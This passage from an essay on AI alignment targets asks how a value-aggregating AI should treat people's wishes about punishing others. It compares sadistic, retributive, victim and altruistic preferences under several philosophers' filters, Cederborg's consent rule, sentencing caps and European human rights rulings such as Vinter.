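Ng's filter prevents this, but it does nearly the opposite of what a designer who wants to exclude sadism and respect retribution would want. Simon's enjoyment counts because it is a feeling. Ruth's wish counts only as far as the sentence makes her happier, so any part of it that she would hold even without hearing the verdict doesn't count. The same applies to Omar. More of Vera's desire counts, because her fear while the burglar is free and her relief when he is not are both feelings. If punishing him left her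 feeling worse, as it did Carlsmith's students, Ng would count that too. He mentions revenge as something people pursue irrationally when it lowers their own welfare and raises nobody else's.

Ng allows that practical dangers may justify ignoring many preferences about others, even felt ones. A designer could exclude Simon on that basis, but the reason for excluding him would then be the danger of rewarding cruelty rather than Ng's distinction.

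### Agreements among people who ignore each other

Contractualists can exclude some desires by how they define the imaginary people who make the agreement. The philosopher Jean Hampton, whom Chang quotes, suggested that the parties to an ideal contract should consider only their own concerns. Otherwise, malicious interests would skew the terms against people whom others hate, and kind interests would skew them toward people whom others love.

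John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagines parties who choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it. They are also "mutually disinterested", so each tries to do well and takes no interest in how the others do. Rawls did not think real people are like this, but he wanted his theory to rest on weak assumptions. He thought the veil would have the same effect as benevolence, because people who don't know who they will be have a reason to protect everyone.

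Omar therefore has no say but gets much of what he wants, since each party might turn out to be the burglar. Each might also turn out to be Vera, so the parties would want laws against burglary and penalties that make those laws effective. This is Dora's reason for punishing, and it doesn't require that anyone deserve to suffer. Ruth cannot add her own reason, because a disinterested party gains nothing from a stranger's deserved pain. Rawls also explicitly rejects Simon's claim, writing that a man who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment, since satisfying it would violate principles he would have accepted behind the veil.

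David Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is closer to a value bargain, because his parties know who they are and negotiate over the gains from cooperation. He too assumes that they don't care about one another's interests, partly because affection can lead to exploitation. A woman devoted to her family may accept terms that are very bad for her, and a bargain that counted her devotion as a benefit to her would make those terms look fair.

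The assumption excludes the desires of Simon, Ruth and Omar alike. Gauthier helps Vera in another way, because he does not let people improve their bargaining position by making others worse off. The burglar could not count Vera's savings as his own in the bargain. Her wish to see him suffer would still be excluded, unless punishing him helped to keep people from breaking the agreement.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He restricts the grounds for rejecting a principle without assuming that people are indifferent to each other. A person may object to what a principle would do to someone in a particular position, but may not appeal to an impersonal value, such as the value of a natural wonder, which is not a claim on anyone's behalf.

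Ruth's reason looks impersonal in this sense. She loses nothing if the burglar goes free, and she objects only that he has escaped what he deserves. The burglar has a strong personal reason to reject a principle that makes him suffer and benefits no one. Vera can object personally to being left unsafe, and perhaps also to living in a community that treats the attack on her as if it did not matter. A public condemnation might answer that last objection without a prison sentence. Omar has no complaint of his own, but the burglar can make Omar's case for him.

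Simon's pleasure is personal, so it might count as an objection under Scanlon's view. It still fails, because Scanlon compares objections one person at a time and does not add them up. In his best-known example, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones would suffer. Similarly, a million people like Simon would have no stronger objection than Simon alone, which answers the problem that Chang raised for Hare.

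### The consent rule

Cederborg's consent rule, from *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, counts a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of counting it.

Cederborg's reason is that a clever AI that wants to hurt someone will find ways around most constraints. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he concludes that the most important thing for an ordinary person is what the AI wants for them. He also rejects a simpler repair to PCEV, which would let delegates vote only for options that leave nobody worse off. He argues that with billions of people, anything an AI does, including nothing, will make somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options left.

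The consent rule removes the fanatics' leverage. Their wish to torment heretics expresses no concern for the heretics' well-being, and no heretic would approve of it, so the fanatics' delegates can no longer vote based on it. In the earlier calculation, the chance of the worst punishment falls to zero, and the heretics no longer have a reason to accept a lesser one. Similarly, a man who would drop his demand for punishment in exchange for extra resources can no longer use that demand to bargain.

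The rule must also apply to the disagreement point. In the example where groups A and B divide one unit of resources, A got 0.675 because B faced half the full punishment if the talks failed. Suppose the rule stops counting A's wish to punish B, but the punishment stays in the disagreement point. A then starts from 0 and B from −0.25, so the total gain from agreeing is 1.25 and each side gains 0.625. A still gets 0.625 of the resources and B only 0.375. They split evenly only if the designer also removes the punishment from the disagreement point. PCEV does this automatically, because the delegates fear only what other delegates might vote for.

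The filters' effect depends heavily on what counts as concern for someone's well-being. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save a heretic's soul. Cederborg relies on a common-sense reading of the terms, which would exclude the inquisitor, but someone has to give the AI that reading.

Cederborg does not discuss murderers, but his two conditions protect them as well. Ruth's wish that a murderer suffer what he deserves is a preference about him that does not express concern for his well-being, and he can refuse to approve it. He could also block the same wish from his victim's family, and a mild punishment as easily as a cruel one.

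A remorseful murderer might approve of being punished, as Moore hoped that he himself would. The AI would then count other people's wish to punish him but ignore the same wish about a murderer who felt no remorse. Idealization could reduce this unfairness if murderers who thought more clearly would accept that they deserved punishment, but nobody knows how many would.

The AI might still imprison a murderer to protect other people, if it treated their wish for safety as a wish about themselves and prison as a means to it. What the murderer deserved would then not affect the sentence. Ruth's demand that the burglar serve five years would not count, but if the judge proposed fifteen, the rule might count her objection that this was too long as concern for his well-being.

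Omar's wish passes easily, which is an advantage over Dworkin's rule. Simon's fails unless the burglar agrees to it.

### The rules compared

The entries for the four people are applications of each rule, since most of its authors did not discuss these cases.

| Rule | Simon (sadist) | Ruth (retributivist) | Vera (victim) | Omar (altruist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham | His pleasure counts | Only her satisfaction counts | Her feelings count | His pleasure counts |
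| Kaplow and Shavell | Counts | Counts as a taste, not as a principle | Counts as part of her well-being | Counts |
| Harsanyi | Does not count | Does not count, as a moral preference | Savings and safety count; resentment does not | Counted at first, not later |
| Dworkin | Does not count, if his pleasure is external | Does not count | Savings and safety count; punishment does not | Does not count |
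| Ng | His pleasure counts | Only her satisfaction counts | Her fear and relief count | Only his feelings count |
| Rawls | Does not count | Does not count | Her security counts | Does not count, but the veil protects the burglar |
| Gauthier | Does not count | Does not count | Savings and safety count | Does not count |
| Scanlon | Loses to the burglar's objection | Does not count, as an impersonal reason | Her personal objections count | The burglar must object for himself |
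| Consent rule | Needs the burglar's approval | Needs the burglar's approval | Savings and safety count; punishment needs his approval | Counts |

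## Can a rule keep retribution and exclude sadism?

None of these filters both counts Ruth's wish as she means it and excludes Simon's. A designer who wants that result could try building a filter from the four marks of a retributive preference: it depends on guilt, it has an upper limit, it stays the same whoever is involved, and the person who holds it would accept it for themselves. Each mark suggests a test in which an AI changes one fact and works out what the person would then want.

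In the innocence test, the AI supposes that the target did nothing wrong, and a retributive wish should disappear. In the limit test, it keeps increasing the punishment, and the person with the wish should eventually object. In the swap test, it replaces the offender or the victim with someone else, and the wish should stay the same. In the self test, it supposes that the person with the wish committed the wrong, and that person should accept the same punishment.

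No questionnaire or brain scan can run these tests reliably. An idealized bargain might, because its delegates represent what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Lying wouldn't help, since the AI would go by what a person would want, not what he claims to want.

### Six wishes

A woman supports the death penalty for a man who raped and murdered a child. If new evidence clears him, she wants him freed. She would object to anyone torturing him before the execution. She would want the same penalty for any man who did this to any child, and she thinks she would deserve it if she did the same. Her wish passes all four tests. Another supporter might want executions only when the killer comes from a group he dislikes, and his wish would fail the swap test. A poll on support for the death penalty would not distinguish between them.

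Vera's son wants to beat the burglar who beat his mother. If the police have the wrong man, he wants the right one. He may be willing to stop at a beating. But he doesn't care what happens to other burglars, and if he had beaten somebody else's mother, he would hope her family never found him. His wish fails the swap test and the self test.

The swap test can also divide a mixed request. Suppose the son asks for eight years in prison, and the AI works out that he would want five for the same attack on a woman he had never met. The filter could count the five years as his view of what the crime deserves and drop the other three. *Revenge as the Dark Double of Retributive Punishment* (Kaufman, 2016) disputes the sharp distinction retributivists usually draw between revenge and retribution. If Kaufman is right, a designer needs another reason to drop the three years. One such reason is equal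 treatment, since a burglar shouldn't serve longer just because his victim has an angrier son.

Suppose a believer thinks murderers go to hell and deserve it, but leaves their punishment to God. His wish fails the limit test because hell never ends, yet he isn't asking an AI to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of what a wrongdoer deserves from the question of who may punish him. An AI that recorded only what the believer thinks murderers deserve would confuse him with someone who wants to build a hell. The designer therefore has to find out who a person wants to do the punishing before running the four tests.

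Another man does want an AI to build a hell for evil people. He would spare the innocent, and he says that he would deserve hell himself if he were evil. This is easy for him to say because he is sure that he isn't evil, and a delegate who understood endless pain might not agree. His wish fails the limit test, but he could pass by asking for ten million years instead, because the test requires only that a wish have a limit. To exclude ten million years, the designer needs a standard of proportionality, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

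A sadist enjoys other people's fear and targets wrongdoers because onlookers then take his side. *Retribution*, a chapter on criminal justice reform, warns that people "willing to support cruelty" have often taken over the language of desert. If he spares innocent people only to escape disapproval, the AI can consider what he would want if nobody would ever find out. He would then want to hurt innocent people too, so his wish fails the innocence test. A more selective sadist might enjoy only the pain of guilty people and pass the test. Both would be pleased if the judge doubled an offender's sentence, but neither would accept a doubled sentence for himself.

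The last of the six is a persecutor who sincerely thinks that abandoning the true faith is a crime that deserves ten years in prison.

| Person | Drops the wish if the target is innocent | Stops at a limit | Wants the same for others | Accepts it for himself or herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty supporter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vera's son | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| Believer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
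| Hell-builder | Yes | No | Yes | Says so |
| Sadist with guilty targets | Sometimes | No | Yes, if they are guilty | No |
| Persecutor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why the persecutor passes

If a woman accused of leaving the faith has in fact been praying in secret, the persecutor wants her released. If she did leave, he would protest if the judge gave her eleven years instead of ten. He would report his own brother for leaving. He says that he would deserve ten years too if he ever lost his faith, and we can suppose that his delegate, who knows him perfectly, agrees.

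R. M. Hare, who worked on this problem for almost two decades, held that anyone who says "I ought to do this" prescribes the same act for every similar case, including cases where the act would be done to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example, in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he has to accept that C should imprison him, and he probably won't. The self test relies on the same reasoning.

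In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare admitted that one kind of person, whom he called the fanatic, can escape this argument. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man so committed to the ideal that debtors deserve a hard time that he disregards his own interests as a debtor. Philosophy Now's *RM Hare 1919 2002* gives a starker example, a sincere Nazi who accepts that he too should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. Papers Past's *Ideas Endangering Peace*, a newspaper report of a lecture from 1966, describes how Hare contrasted the fanatic with the nationalist, who pursues his own country's interests and disregards everyone else's. Hare thought pure nationalism was easy to attack if the nationalist was prepared to think. Peter is more like the nationalist. He would not agree to suffer if he had grown up in the part of town he hates, so he fails the self test.

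Hare later tried to deal with the fanatic as well. He argued that an ideal is only a preference about how everyone should act, and should be weighted by how many people hold it and how strongly. He thought that letting one's own ideal override other people's stronger desires would be a kind of egoism. On this view, unbelievers should stay free if they mind going to prison more than the persecutor and his fellow believers mind leaving them free. A large enough group of persecutors would still outweigh them.

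Ruth loses in the same way, because the burglar surely minds five years in prison more than she minds his going free. Hare could still justify jailing a criminal. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, a judge considers whether she would accept being robbed by the prisoner if she let him go, and the objections of his future victims outweigh his objection to jail. But protecting future victims is Dora's reason for prison, not Ruth's. The entry also discusses whether Hare derived utilitarianism from the meaning of moral words or assumed it to rescue his theory. Either way, his repair would turn the filter back into a sum of preferences, in which desert is no reason to punish.

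*Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) asks whether Hare has to say that a consistent fanatic makes no error. Most people would say that the persecutor is mistaken about what counts as a wrong, but none of the four tests checks for that mistake.

A stricter definition of retribution doesn't solve the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, illiberal people also distinguish wrongs that call for punishment from wrongs that don't, but they draw the line elsewhere. Peter's appeal to desert fails by definition because he wants people to suffer for where they come from rather than for anything they did. The persecutor's appeal doesn't fail that way, because people can intelligibly punish an act that isn't wrong.

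The designer might require that the person punished be blameworthy. A reworded version of the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to people who "culpably commit" wrongs. A woman who has honestly thought about God and stopped believing is hard to blame, since nobody can choose beliefs at will. But the persecutor can answer that he is punishing her for announcing her disbelief in the market, where children could hear, and not for the disbelief itself.

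Better information might help more. If the persecutor's case depends on a god who doesn't exist, or on a misreading of a holy book, his delegate will drop it. But he may also think that a woman who leaves the faith betrays the community that raised her, and no fact about God would refute that.

The designer could add a rule that only violations of other people's rights deserve punishment. Murder and rape, the clearest cases of deserved punishment, both fit this rule. But the persecutor rejects it, so the designer would be deciding the question the parties disagree about. Some mainstream retributivists would also object. Michael Moore, for example, thinks any moral wrong is at least presumptively a basis for punishment.

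### What human rights law forbids

An output limit lets the designer ignore motives. If nobody may torture prisoners, it doesn't matter whether Simon or the persecutor is asking for it. One precedent is Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. Mavronicola (2014) explains in *Inhuman and Degrading Punishment, Dignity, and the Limits of Retribution* that this ban is absolute. Once a punishment counts as inhuman or degrading, no good consequence can justify it, so Simon could not justify it by finding a million spectators.

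Judges have applied the ban without trying to settle what each crime deserves. In *Vinter et al. v. The United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that a grossly disproportionate sentence would violate Article 3, but expected this only on "rare and unique occasions". It called fair punishment a matter of "rational debate and civilised disagreement" and left countries some freedom to set their own sentences.

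The case was about whether a state may lock someone up forever because he deserves it. English judges must sentence every murderer to life, usually with a minimum term after which he can apply for release. For the gravest murders they can instead make a whole life order, which means only a government minister can release the prisoner. The policy was to release prisoners only if they were terminally ill or seriously incapacitated. Douglas Vinter had murdered a colleague, left prison after about nine years and then murdered his wife. The other two applicants were serving whole life orders, one for five murders and the other for four.

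The British government argued that some crimes are grave enough to deserve lifelong imprisonment "for the purposes of pure punishment". It said the gravity of a murder never changes, so a later review would offer only a tenuous hope of release. Ruth could make the same argument.

The judges found a violation by 16 votes to one, according to the Court's press release, *Whole life orders should include the possibility of review* (2013). They reasoned that prison is meant to punish, deter, protect the public and rehabilitate, and that the balance between these purposes can shift over the decades. Without a review, a prisoner can never atone for what he did. A whole life order also becomes more severe the longer he lives, so a sentence that was just at first may become unjust. The judges cited a German ruling that human dignity requires giving every prisoner some chance of freedom, and the statute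 of the International Criminal Court, which provides for a review of life sentences after 25 years.

Under this ruling, a state can still hold a prisoner until he dies if he remains dangerous, provided that it reviews his case. Mavronicola concludes from the ruling that the retributive part of a sentence must end at some point, after which only danger to the public can justify keeping someone in prison. This goes a little beyond the judgment, which still lists punishment among the legitimate reasons for detention and doesn't specify when that reason stops applying. But the judges' own example of a justified refusal to release someone is a prisoner who is still dangerous.

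The ruling remains controversial. Judge Villiger, the only dissenter, objected that the Court had decided in the abstract instead of examining whether each man's punishment had become inhuman. Sirota and Baldwin (2026), in *Can states throw away the key?*, compare European, Canadian and New Zealand law and argue that a life sentence with no prospect of release does not inherently violate human rights.

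The Vinter judgment also had little visible effect on time served. The Court later rejected a complaint from another murderer, Arthur Hutchinson, by 14 votes to three, because British courts had since clarified how reviews work (Irish Legal News, *Triple murderer and rapist Arthur Hutchinson suffered no violation of article 3*). At the time of that hearing, England had 56 prisoners serving whole life orders. *Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom* records that no prisoner serving such an order had been released since the Vinter judgment.

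The Court's point about time would matter more if a powerful AI could extend people's lives. A whole life sentence, which judges now treat as the maximum, might then last a thousand years and would have no upper limit.

### Desert as a range

Article 3 restrains only extreme punishments, but the legal scholar Norval Morris proposed a limit on every sentence. In his theory, limiting retributivism, desert sets an upper limit and occasionally a lower one. Other aims, such as deterrence, equality and parsimony, determine the exact sentence within these limits (Frase 1997, *Sentencing Principles in Theory and Practice*).

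Suppose people want the burglar to serve anywhere from one to nine years, and nearly everyone could tolerate a sentence between two and six. The parties to a bargain could limit the sentence to that range. Dora's evidence about deterrence and Omar's concern for the burglar's future might then lead them to choose three years. Ruth would get less than the five years she wants, but nobody could push the sentence to nine, whatever their motive.

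People who disagree about punishment already live with arrangements like this. Frase (2003), in *Limiting Retributivism*, calls Morris's theory the consensus model and finds some version of it in the sentencing systems of almost all American states. But the model doesn't specify how high the upper limit should be, so a legislature could adopt it and still allow very long sentences.

Ruth might object that the ranges for different crimes can overlap, so a judge could give a robber who seems likely to rob again a longer sentence than a murderer who seems harmless. She would think this gets the order backwards. Some retributivists reply that vagueness leaves judges less freedom than Morris supposed. Even if nobody knows how many years a robbery deserves, it deserves fewer than a murder, and once a country has ranked its crimes, judges may have little room to adjust any one sentence.

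Robinson (2003), in *The A.L.I.’s Proposed Distributive Principle of ‘Limiting Retributivism’*, suspects that the approach may amount to pure desert in practice. For example, judges can depart from desert to deter crime only as far as the departure actually deters it, which is often not very far. Ruth would welcome this today. But an AI that could predict who will reoffend would make the practical aims more effective, and those aims would then determine more of the sentence.

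### A cap, a list and a trial

A cap on punishment stops anyone who wants to build a hell, even if they sincerely think eternal pain is proportionate. It also weakens the fanatics' position in the imaginary lottery, because the other delegates have less to fear. A sadist can still ask for the maximum punishment the cap allows.

The cap disadvantages people who think some crimes deserve a harsher punishment than it allows. If prison is the harshest penalty allowed, the woman who supports the death penalty loses what she thinks is the only fitting response to the murder of a child. She might still tolerate this more easily than a sentence that was too harsh, since retributivists object less to punishing too little than to punishing too much. Any country that permits plea bargains already chooses to punish some criminals less than they deserve.

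The designer also has to decide what the cap should limit. The legal scholar Adam Kolber argues that the severity of a punishment depends at least partly on how unpleasant the prisoner finds it, so five years in the same prison may be harsher for one person than for another. An AI that could measure suffering might adjust each prisoner's conditions until everyone suffered equally, but it would then have to make prison worse for those who cope well. Many retributivists prefer to measure what prisoners lose, such as freedom of movement and privacy, and to help those who would suffer exceptionally, for instance by giving extra blankets to someone very sensitive to cold. A cap on treatment alone could allow terrible suffering in an unusual case, so the designer may also need a cap on suffering, which should never be used as a target.

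A cap on punishment does not stop the persecutor. If it allows six years for burglary, he can ask for six years for unbelief. The designer therefore also needs a list of punishable wrongs that the parties agree on. Burglars' delegates could agree that burglary is wrong, because even burglars don't want to be burgled, but unbelievers' delegates would never agree that unbelief is wrong. Such a list requires less agreement from an offender than the consent rule does. He has to agree only that the act is wrong, and he cannot veto his own sentence.

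If a simple majority can add to the list of punishable wrongs, persecutors can add unbelief wherever they are the majority. Requiring unanimity would let a few slaveholders keep slavery off the list. A high threshold short of unanimity would stop either a bare majority or a few holdouts from deciding, but if there are many slaveholders, it still depends on idealization to change their minds. The list must also describe acts rather than use labels such as "murder", because everyone might agree to punish murder and then discover that some of them think it includes abortion.

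The list disadvantages a sincere retributivist whenever her view of wrongdoing is unusual. Someone who thinks that killing animals for food is a grave crime would have to accept that it goes unpunished, even though her view might be correct.

A fair trial addresses mistakes about who did what. *The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution* points out that a bare retributive response typically comes without procedural safeguards. At a trial, Peter has to prove that a particular person did a particular thing, and he can't prove that of a whole part of town. A trial also means that Vera's son doesn't carry out the punishment himself. Many social contract theorists think people transfer their right to punish to the state. Others think anyone may in principle punish a wrongdoer, and some would reduce his sentence by whatever a vigilante has already done to him.

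Requiring a trial lets some guilty people go free for lack of proof. Retributivists mostly accept this, because they think that punishing an innocent person wrongs him. But they want more than a fair procedure. Rosebury notes that when Amnesty International called for bringing the people behind the September 11 attacks to justice, it must have meant more than putting them through fair procedures, since innocent defendants go through those too. A trial also would not protect the unbeliever. She did what her accusers allege, so a court could follow every rule of evidence and still convict her of something that should not be a crime.

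Even if an AI knew everyone's past and had little need of evidence, the accused might still be entitled to hear the charge, answer it in public and explain why he acted as he did. A designer who dropped the trial on the assumption that the AI was always right would also remove the easiest way for other people to notice its mistakes.

### What could take the place of suffering?

Ruth might agree to a lower cap if she could get much of what she values in another way, such as through censure, a public and official declaration that the burglar did wrong. Censure would satisfy communicative retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve condemnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that their view may be the best fallback for retributivists who can't justify the suffering. But even communicative retributivists may want some penalty, because a rapist who received only a stern letter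 might reasonably conclude that nobody took his crime seriously. The censure must also come from the right source. The philosopher Antony Duff thinks that only the state may punish crimes, because it speaks for the whole community. He might doubt that an AI's verdict expressed anyone's condemnation.

An offender can also acknowledge the wrong himself. In the revenge experiments, victims were most satisfied when the offender showed that his attitude had changed, so acknowledgment would probably suit Vera and her son better than censure alone. Some retributivists also think that what a person does after a crime, including acknowledging it, can reduce the punishment he deserves. Vinter pleaded guilty to murdering his wife and told his lawyer not to ask for leniency, because he did not want to add to her family's grief. The judge still imposed a whole life order.

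Duff would not let remorse replace punishment entirely. He argues that a wrongdoer who voluntarily takes on hardships does not cancel other people's right to punish him unless he has also faced public criticism and ostracism. Even then, Duff argues, the state should discourage the practice. An AI might be able to produce remorse by altering the burglar's mind, but then Vera would hear an apology he had not come to by himself. If the AI left his mind alone, an unrepentant burglar could refuse to apologize.

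Repair means making up for the damage. The word "retribution" comes from a Latin verb that, on one account, once referred to compensation between tribes. Returning Vera's savings and paying for a safer house would give her most of what she wants. It might also satisfy someone who thinks, as Victor Tadros does, that criminals have a duty to make up for the harm they caused, but Tadros is a critic of retributivism. Repair is impossible after a murder, and Ruth would point out that a rich burglar could repay Vera without noticing the cost.

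Incapacitation means preventing further crimes, through prison or through gentler supervision that an AI might make possible. Dora would accept it, and so would a negative retributivist, who thinks desert only limits what the state may do. So would those supporters of the death penalty who mainly want to be sure that a murderer never kills again. Incapacitation offers a positive retributivist very little, even if it is unpleasant, because punishment has to be intentional. Some would object on the burglar's behalf. G. W. F. Hegel and Herbert Morris thought that wrongdoers have a right to be punished, meaning a right to be treated as responsible people and not as dangerous animals.

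If the burglar had publicly admitted what he did, repaid Vera and spent three years in prison as a punishment, Ruth might regret the missing two years but still think he had answered for the crime. But Kant would have wanted the islanders to execute their last murderer before leaving the island, even if the murderer had confessed, given the victim's family everything he owned and was about to live alone where he could hurt nobody.

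## Would excluding retributive views be fair to those who hold them?

A cap on punishment might give Ruth less than she wants, but her delegate could still argue for the burglar's five years. A filter against retribution would force her delegate to negotiate as though she had no opinion about what the burglar deserves, and the designer would owe her an explanation for that.

### The case for including her

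A value bargain has authority over Ruth because she, or an idealized version of her, would accept its terms. If the designer excludes her view of justice before the bargaining starts, he can only tell her that she would have accepted the terms if she had held a different view.

Gabriel denies that the designer's task is to find the true moral theory and build it into a machine. Even someone who found it could not expect to persuade everyone, because reasonable people hold different values that evidence and argument alone will not reconcile. Building the theory in would impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could lead to domination. The same reasoning applies to the theory that nobody deserves to suffer.

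Retributivism is also too old and widespread to dismiss as a careless mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to ancient and medieval thought. The Hebrew Bible and the Quran both contain laws of equal retaliation, although the Quran also urges the victim's family to pardon. It would be hard to justify leaving retributivists out of a bargain that is supposed to represent humanity. This history doesn't show that they are right, however, since slavery was once just as widely accepted.

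Arbital compares the problem to a dispute between two scientists, one of whom thinks the mass of an electron is a million times larger than the other does. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure or a compromise figure written into it, but they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Filtering out retributive views would be like writing in one scientist's figure. The comparison is imperfect because ethics has no agreed equivalent of an experiment, and Arbital concedes that different people may not even be asking the same moral questions.

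Yudkowsky suggests testing whether a rule is fair by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build a superintelligent AI but are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He asks what advice he would give them, then follows it himself. An opponent of retribution can apply the same test by imagining retributivist programmers who plan to exclude everyone who would let a murderer go unpunished. She would probably tell them to include people who disagree with them, and Ruth could give her the same advice.

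Similar doubts arise about AI systems today. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three ways of giving an AI values: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and "constitutional AI", which uses a written list of principles. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* (2025), a summary by their research group, MINT, they conclude that none of these gives an AI's output political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that either experts or the affected public could write the list for constitutional AI. Either group could also write a filter, but given how many people say that murderers deserve to die, a filter against retribution would probably have to come from experts.

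### Would excluded people fight?

There is also a practical reason to include retributivists. Arbital argues that people can most easily agree on a procedure before anyone knows what it will produce. No one has a good argument for telling strangers to use their idealized wishes instead of someone else's, so including everyone is the obvious choice to agree on. Once a designer excludes one large group, every other group has a reason to fight over who decides the next exclusion. A government that expected the AI to release the murderers it had imprisoned might try to sabotage the AI or build its own.

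A reader commenting on Arbital's page points out that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural policy is to give each person just enough influence to keep them from causing trouble. Researchers, investors and regulators would then get much more than an equal vote, while prisoners, who can hardly threaten an AI project, might get nothing. The fear of conflict is therefore a reason to include retributivists only while they have the power to cause it.

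People also don't always revolt when they lose a political dispute about punishment. France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when most French people told pollsters they wanted to keep it, and there was no uprising. But supporters of the death penalty could still vote and campaign to bring it back. They might have reacted differently if the government had announced that it would never again count their opinions on the subject.

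### The case for excluding her

The burglar has to live under the agreement too. *The Rights of the Guilty* applies contractualism to punishment, starting from Rawls's principle that coercion is justified only when all reasonable citizens can accept it. One difficulty is deciding whether people guilty of the worst crimes count among those citizens. If they don't, the others can agree to almost anything at their expense, and Ruth can hardly complain about being excluded herself. If they do, the state can punish them only for a reason they could accept.

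The burglar can accept safety as such a reason, but he can accept desert only if he shares Ruth's view. She might answer that he probably does share it when someone else is the burglar, and that he cannot fairly drop it at his own trial. This is a good answer to a hypocrite, but not to a burglar who has always thought punishment for its own sake is wrong.

*Accountability in Criminal Justice* (2023) warns that when people think lawbreakers deserve punishment and stop empathizing with them, even extreme punishment comes to seem normal. If so, Ruth's moderate wish could do harm by making harsher wishes respectable. She could reply that what lawbreakers deserve also limits how severely they should be punished, and that people who want to deter crime or feel safe can ask for extreme sentences too.

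### Does anyone deserve to suffer?

Some philosophers would go further and say that a filter against retribution excludes nothing but a mistake.

T. M. Scanlon, whose contractualism considers only personal objections, rejects what he calls the Desert Thesis, the idea that it is morally better for a wrongdoer to suffer some loss because of the wrong. He still thinks people are responsible for what they do. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he says that blaming someone means changing your relationship with them in response to what they did. If a friend betrays you, you may stop confiding in him, and this can be justified even if his unhappiness does no good. Scanlon thinks that punishment needs a different justification, such as protecting people, and that offenders must have had a fair chance to avoid it. A retributivist can answer that ending a friendship may be a fitting response to betrayal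 but is far too little for murder, and that the victim's family may have had no relationship with the killer to end.

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) uses one of Kant's ideas to argue against retribution. Kant thought that if our acts were merely events in time, we could not be responsible for them in a way that would make us deserve to suffer. He concluded that they must have a source outside time. Parfit accepted Kant's first claim but thought our acts are merely events in time, so he concluded that nobody can deserve to suffer. Many retributivists reject that first claim. They say a burglar is responsible if he understood what he was doing and could respond to reasons against it, whatever caused his character.

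Derk Pereboom attacks this reply in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). He imagines Plum, who murders someone for selfish reasons. In the first version, neuroscientists control how Plum reaches his decision. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish, and in the last, ordinary causes did. In all four versions, Plum understands what he is doing and can respond to reasons. Most people feel that he doesn't deserve to suffer in the first version, and Pereboom finds no difference between one version and the next that would make him deserve it in the last. Retributivists can argue in the other direction that if the ordinary murderer clearly deserves punishment and no difference matters, the programmed one deserves it too. Or they can say that Plum is innocent in the first version because other people are using him as a tool.

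Gregg Caruso argues in *Rejecting Retributivism* (2021) that because punishment does serious harm, the burden of proof is on anyone who justifies it by desert. They must show to a high standard that people have the kind of free will that desert requires, and he thinks nobody has done so after centuries of debate. He and Pereboom would instead restrain dangerous offenders without blaming them, as we quarantine people with an infectious disease. A retributivist can reply that this also does serious harm on the basis of a disputed theory, since it confines people who, according to that theory, deserve nothing bad. Caruso's argument is also mainly about what we may do to offenders, so it supports limiting punishment more directly than it supports ignoring Ruth's opinion.

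Ruth can also reply that if the sceptics are right about desert, her delegate in an idealized bargain should discover this and drop her wish without a filter. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. If the sceptics are wrong, the filter will have made their error permanent. Arbital makes the same argument against giving animals a vote from the start, because humanity's idealized wishes could add them later if that turned out to be right.

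Arbital admits that programmers could use this argument to justify including only themselves and letting their own idealized wishes decide whether to add anyone else. The argument also assumes that Ruth and the sceptics would eventually agree. If they still disagreed after hearing every argument, only a filter would stop Ruth's delegate from bargaining for deserved suffering, and neither side would have a test the other accepts.

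### Reasons that others can accept

Rawls meant his idea of public reason for people who will go on disagreeing. He thought that when citizens use the state's power on fundamental matters, they should offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. They may have religious or philosophical reasons of their own, but they also need to give more widely shared ones. For example, someone who supports a law because God demands it should also offer a reason such as that it will make the streets safer.

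The legal philosopher Chad Flanders argues that retributivism fails this test because it rests on claims that people can reasonably dispute. Hoskins (2022) replies that on Flanders's reading, public reason would rule out every prominent justification of punishment. Deterrence, for instance, involves hurting one person to influence others, which many people think is wrong. Hoskins argues that public reason should instead require retributivists to build their case from political commitments that citizens of a liberal democracy already share. He thinks some prominent versions of retributivism can meet this requirement.

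One version that might qualify appeals to fairness. Everyone benefits from the law against burglary, and everyone has to restrain themselves for it to work. The burglar takes the benefit without accepting the restraint, and punishment removes his unfair advantage. But Ruth thinks he deserves prison because he beat an old woman. Calling the beating an unfair advantage over people who restrain themselves misses most of what was wrong with it. Public reason might therefore allow the sentence she wants while discouraging her from giving her real reason for it. Religious citizens already have to translate their views in this way, so the burden is familiar, but it falls more heavily on her than on Dora.

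Rawls's views on desert don't settle whether excluding retributive views would be fair. *Accountability in Criminal Justice* cites him for the claim that desert is not a plausible foundation for justice. But his best-known arguments about desert concern income and talent, and scholars dispute how far they extend to punishment.

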